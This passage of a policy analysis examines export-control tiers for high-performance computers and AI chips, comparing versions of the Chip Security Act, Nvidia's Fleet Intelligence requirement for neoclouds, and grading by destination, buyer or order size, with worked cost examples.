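The licensing threshold for civilian buyers in the higher-risk group rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, mainly because ordinary hardware had become faster. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many exceeded the 1996 threshold.

Buyers could also combine ordinary processors. In 1998 Los Alamos National Laboratory built a cluster of 70 processors, rated at nearly 38,000 MTOPS, in four days for about $150,000. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995) had already concluded that governments could not effectively control exports of some computers. Other countries were reluctant to help. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*, a review of the 1998 controls, says that only the United States and Britain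 opposed a proposal among 33 countries to lift controls on all computers below 4,000 MTOPS.

Officials simplified the tiers as they raised the thresholds. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) records their decision to merge the civilian and military thresholds for the higher-risk group. A few months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged the two lowest-risk groups of countries.

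The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the speed measure itself in 2006. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula overstated the scientific capability of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. The new measure was based on high-precision arithmetic, so officials had to convert several other thresholds. For one of them, they found a processor that scored close to the threshold on the old measure, the Intel 386, and calculated its score on the new one. They also discovered that earlier revisions had repeatedly overlooked a 500-MTOPS threshold in another part of the rules.

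As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required a signed safeguard plan with applications to export high-performance computers to certain countries. Officials relaxed the safeguard system mainly by raising the computing speed at which it applied.

AI chips might be easier to control, because few companies can make good ones and a built-in key costs far less than guards and auditors. But a fixed TPP boundary will cover more ordinary products over time. A regulator that raises the boundary should specify what happens to chips already in use. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) ended licence conditions on machines already sold once those machines no longer needed a licence. A similar rule for chips could let an owner switch off a meter after the boundary rose, even if the owner had enough of those chips for a very large training run.

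### When an exemption is worthwhile

Small producers have the best case for lighter duties when compliance has a large fixed cost. Let *K* be the fixed cost of adding a feature to a design, *c* the extra cost per chip, and *v* the feature's value per chip to the public. Requiring it is worthwhile if the maker sells *n* chips and

*n* × (*v* − *c*) > *K*

If *K* is $3 million and *v* − *c* is $50, the maker has to sell more than 60,000 chips to justify the requirement. A start-up that sells 10,000 would spend $300 per chip on fixed costs for a net benefit of $50.

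Grading by performance doesn't solve this problem, because a small company may make a very fast chip. Exempting small producers would help, but it would create another notch, and one buyer could still combine thousands of exempt chips. Sharing a validated security block may be better. If that cut *K* to $300,000, the requirement would be worthwhile above 6,000 chips and could cover the start-up too.

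### When another tier costs too much

More tiers can match duties to chips more closely, but each new boundary adds a cost. Suppose the ideal strictness rises steadily with performance, and the harm from a mismatch grows with the square of its size. Dividing chips into *g* equal groups then cuts the total harm to 1/*g*² of its level with one group. The table uses assumed values of $180 million a year for the harm with one group and $10 million a year for running each boundary.

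| Groups | Boundaries | Harm from poor matches ($ million) | Cost of boundaries ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 30 | 41 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 40 | 47 |

With these invented figures, three groups are best, as in the running example. The second boundary reduces the harm by $25 million, so it would be worth adding if it cost less than that. The third reduces it by only about $9 million. If each boundary cost $30 million, a single cutoff would be best.

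The cost of an extra tier depends heavily on how much judgment its boundary requires. Comparing a chip's TPP with a published number takes little work, but deciding case by case takes much more. Under the 1997 computer law, up to five agencies had ten days to review each proposed sale in the notification range. GAO counted 938 notifications in about thirteen months. The agencies let 828 sales proceed without a licence and required applications for 101. They eventually denied 6 of those applications and returned 79 without a decision, which also blocked the sales. That much review may have been reasonable for stopping dangerous exports, but it would be excessive for deciding whether a chip needs a device key.

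## Grading by destination, buyer or order size instead of chip performance

Recent American proposals use a chip's speed mainly to decide whether a rule covers it. The duties then depend on the chip's destination, the buyer or the size of the order. A chipmaker knows none of these when it decides what to build into the chip.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help officials detect when exported AI chips reach a country that is not allowed to have them. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a much looser version as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026. The table compares the two.

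| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 House text |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Location verification on every covered chip before export | Some mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any feasible technique that verifies location | Audits, company assurances, pings, or others that the Commerce Department approves |
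| Variation | None mentioned | By region and by party |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required of licence holders | Optional for the department to require |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Department must require those it finds appropriate, within about three years of enactment | Department may require them, within about four years for the first round |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the duty harms US competitiveness and national security, among other conditions |

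The bill changed in stages. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House accepted periodic audits and certifications from American companies in place of location signals. Huizenga also drafted a version for the previous year's defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed another version in March 2026, which required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires a mechanism only as far as is consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department must send to Congress within 210 days. A reluctant department could therefore limit what it has to enforce by recommending very little.

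The June text covers chips and computers in export entry 3A090 and several related entries if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary central processors and network switch chips. The requirements for covered products do not depend on speed. A B300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H200, but the same buyer in the same country could satisfy the law in the same way for both.

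However, the requirements depend heavily on who the buyer is. Companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries and other organisations that the department considers reliable can periodically confirm that all their chips are accounted for, if they keep secure control of them through repair and disposal. The bill calls these confirmations attestations, but they rely on the organisation's word, unlike the signed statement from a chip described earlier. An American cloud company in Malaysia might therefore file a signed inventory, while a local rival has to answer pings or admit auditors.

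This makes some sense, because a large cloud company has a lot to lose from lying and a shell company has almost nothing. But it also means the owners with the largest fleets get the method that depends most on trust.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, that owners could prepare for the audits because the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. Huizenga's June text keeps the word "periodic". An owner who had sold its chips could borrow similar ones for the inspection, unless the auditor checked each chip's device identity against a registry. The bill would allow such a registry, since the department could keep a record of every covered product's location and current user.

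The bill does not cover most of the running example's top tier. It does not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes, or anything that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. An interconnect restriction would almost certainly hinder those functions. Cotton's version directed officials to study ways to verify workloads and to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips, but the June text mentions neither.

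The bill also applies no duties to chips inside the United States. This spares domestic buyers, but smugglers buy chips there too, as did the network that relabelled chips in American warehouses. If a maker installs location software only on chips it knows are for export, a chip bought in Texas and smuggled abroad won't have it. Putting the same firmware on every data-centre chip would be an easy fix, but the bill doesn't require it.

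### Status in the defence bill

The Act now depends on the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, relayed news that the Senate's package of amendments would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts sales of chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

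Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last leader whose approval the three bills needed, according to Faisal. Scott backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Both chambers would still have to pass the combined bill, and the president would have to sign it.

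The negotiated wording may differ from Huizenga's. Faisal describes the Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. If the president signed the bill at the end of December with the June deadlines unchanged, the basic duty would begin by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms from the first review might not arrive until the end of 2030.

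### What supporters and industry say

Supporters point first to the scale of smuggling. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that diverted American chips have powered Chinese AI models and that the bill would make existing controls more effective. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Scott, a Republican, was just as insistent at a hearing on 3 December. The opening statement in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) names intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. Location checks address the intermediaries but not remote access, which leaves the chips where they are supposed to be.

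The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025 it joined other industry bodies in asking the House for a full review of feasibility and standards before any mandate. In their letter, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that they might cost too much without achieving their purpose. In March 2026 the association described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

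Nvidia's engineers apparently thought the safeguards were feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays Foster's summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation.

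Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account isn't enough on its own, but it fits the other evidence. Nvidia's data-centre chips already have certified keys, and its Fleet Intelligence tool already reports locations. The association's claim that the method is "untested" is better supported, because nobody has shown that it works across a very large fleet whose owners are trying to cheat. Feasibility is less of an obstacle than it was in 2025, now that the bill would accept an audit instead of a ping.

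Cost looks like a weak objection to location checks. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. IAPS's estimate for a smaller network is under $1 million. Even $12.5 million is only about half a percent of the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned in one quarter from selling less advanced chips to China.

A more serious worry for industry is that foreign customers won't trust chips that report to Washington. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and a mandate could make Huawei's products more attractive to other governments. Congress has partly addressed this concern. According to an FDD Action alert (2026), the concessions in the March version included a yearly assessment of how foreign chips compare with American ones and a promise that the mechanisms would not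 affect how chips work. The June text would also let the department waive the requirements, but only after giving Congress thirty days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

Nvidia has changed its position on smuggling considerably. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. At the December hearing, he told senators that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), presents Fleet Intelligence as part of the answer but adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

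### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Three days before that hearing, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips. The requirement depends on what kind of business the buyer runs and where, so it is a private version of grading by buyer and destination.

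Neoclouds are a reasonable group to start with because they buy chips in bulk and let other companies use them, and some operate in places that worry American officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote access requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers unusually prone to diversion.

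Such groupings also include many honest buyers. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the reseller International Computer Concepts, which has an Asian hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported measures against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Rudometkin said the company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

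A supplier has limited power to enforce such a requirement. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that switches the software off. This is a strong threat to a company planning to expand, but it means little to a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery, or to anyone who buys the chips second-hand. A buyer might also avoid the requirement by claiming the chips are for its own use.

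The hardware still matters, because Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips outside confidential-computing mode. The requirement will therefore produce stronger evidence for a neocloud's B200s than for its H200s.

### Grading by the size of the order

In March 2026, press reports described a draft US export rule that would have based requirements on the number of chips in an order. A buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips could have been exempt if the maker monitored the chips and the buyer ran software to stop them from joining a larger cluster. The requirements would have become stricter for orders near 100,000 chips and again near 200,000. Officials withdrew the draft the same month.

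The draft targeted large training runs more directly than a performance tier does, because the added duties near 100,000 chips would apply to the few buyers capable of frontier training. A buyer of a few hundred chips would accept two light governance features, monitoring and software-based interconnect restrictions, in return for less paperwork.

Counting chips is a crude way to measure order size, because 999 B300s have a combined TPP of about 60 million and 999 H200s only about 16 million. A buyer who wants to stay under 1,000 chips therefore has an incentive to choose the fastest ones available. Tier boundaries create the opposite problem by giving designers a reason to make chips slower. Measuring orders by total TPP removes the buyer's incentive. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which the Commerce Department abandoned that May, used this method. Buyers in most countries could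 have imported chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year without an individual licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 750 B200s.

Order sizes are also easy to manipulate. The 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example needs 12,900 B200s for 100 days, and a buyer could get them in 13 orders of fewer than 1,000. Counting a buyer's total imports over a year would prevent one company from hiding a large purchase this way, but 13 companies with the same secret owner could still split the purchase among themselves.

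The anti-clustering software is meant to deal with this. Suppose it forced each group of 999 chips to train separately and exchange updates only rarely. If efficiency falls with the number of groups as Epoch AI's figures imply, the run would need about 24 orders instead of 13. That would nearly double the cost, which would deter a commercial buyer more than a government. But the owner would control the machines running the software and could try to remove it. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, another software restriction, did not last long.

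### Certified chips in exchange for larger imports

A 2025 proposal from rebuilding.tech uses order size as an incentive. Buyers in less trusted countries could exceed a low import limit only with chips certified to have tamper-resistant features. A large cluster in a risky place would therefore consist mostly of chips that are hard to misuse.

Under this scheme, makers would gain sales by adding features. Suppose developing the features costs $30 million and each additional chip sold brings $20,000 in profit. The maker would recover that cost after 1,500 extra sales, or somewhat more counting the features' cost per chip. Crossing a tier boundary only costs the designer money, but the certificate opens a market that the import limit would otherwise close, if customers there are willing to buy certified chips.

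Rudometkin's remark about Fleet Intelligence suggests that some of them would be. Congress has also shown interest in this kind of bargain. Cotton's bill and Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department recommend ways to loosen export rules for chips with security mechanisms.

A buyer could cheat by creating several companies, each of which imports uncertified chips up to the limit. Deciding what the certificate should require is a harder problem. Without a proven usage meter, a certificate introduced soon could require little more than device identity, attestation and resistance to tampering.

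### Shell buyers and resale

| Basis for grading | What it targets | Likely evasion | When the maker learns which features a chip needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | The capability of each chip | Designs just under a boundary; pooling weaker chips | During design |
| Destination | Smuggling routes | Shipping through a country with lighter duties | At export, and again if the chip moves |
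| Buyer | Owners likely to resell or hide their work | Shell companies and resale | At sale, and again at each resale |
| Order size | Large clusters | Split orders | At sale, though a later order can change the answer |
| Security certificate | Large clusters in risky places | Several buyers, each under the import limit | During design, if the maker wants the certificate |

Grading by destination or buyer suits smuggling much better than grading by speed. An H200 held by a reseller with no history is a greater risk than a faster B300 in an American company's building. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on to China. The shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

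But smugglers will respond to the grading. Suppose exporters ship a million chips a year, and a fifth go to buyers that officials rate as high-risk. Smugglers divert 10% of those chips and 1% of the rest, for a total of 28,000. Checking only the high-risk buyers would cover 71% of the diverted chips with a fifth of the effort. If smugglers then moved half of their high-risk business to buyers rated low-risk, the checks would cover only 36%. The same could happen with countries, since listing five of them gives smugglers a reason to route chips through others.

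Grading by destination or buyer matters more when a duty is expensive. Exempting low-risk buyers from pings saves almost nothing, so it makes sense to ping every exported data-centre chip wherever it goes. Inspections cost more, so it makes sense to concentrate them on risky buyers, with some random visits to the others to ensure that a low-risk rating doesn't rule out an inspection.

### Features that come before the buyer

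Transformer's article estimates that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. During that time, the maker can calculate the chip's TPP and so knows which performance tier it will fall into, but the maker can't know whether a particular chip will go to a university in Ohio or a start-up in Jakarta.

If a rule required usage meters only for buyers in certain countries, chipmakers would have to build a separate version for those countries or put the meter in every chip. Separate versions are expensive, and a trader could buy the unmetered version elsewhere and ship it to those countries. Most makers would probably put the meter in every chip and activate it only in chips sold to those countries. Exempt buyers would then own chips with a dormant meter.

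Grading by buyer works only for duties that can be added or changed after manufacture, such as location software, more frequent reports, audits and licences. The Chip Security Act stayed within that limit by not calling for new hardware, which was possible because Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain the necessary key. IAPS thought that rolling out location checks could take as little as six months.

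A rule that varies duties by buyer still needs a minimum set of hardware features, including the key, on every chip it may later cover, because chips can be resold. Suppose an American company closes a data centre in Malaysia and sells its 4,000 H200s to a local firm. The chips' performance tier stays the same, but under the June text the new owner might have to accept pings, whereas the old owner filed an inventory. The maker can send the new owner software for the pings, but it can't add a key that the chips lack.
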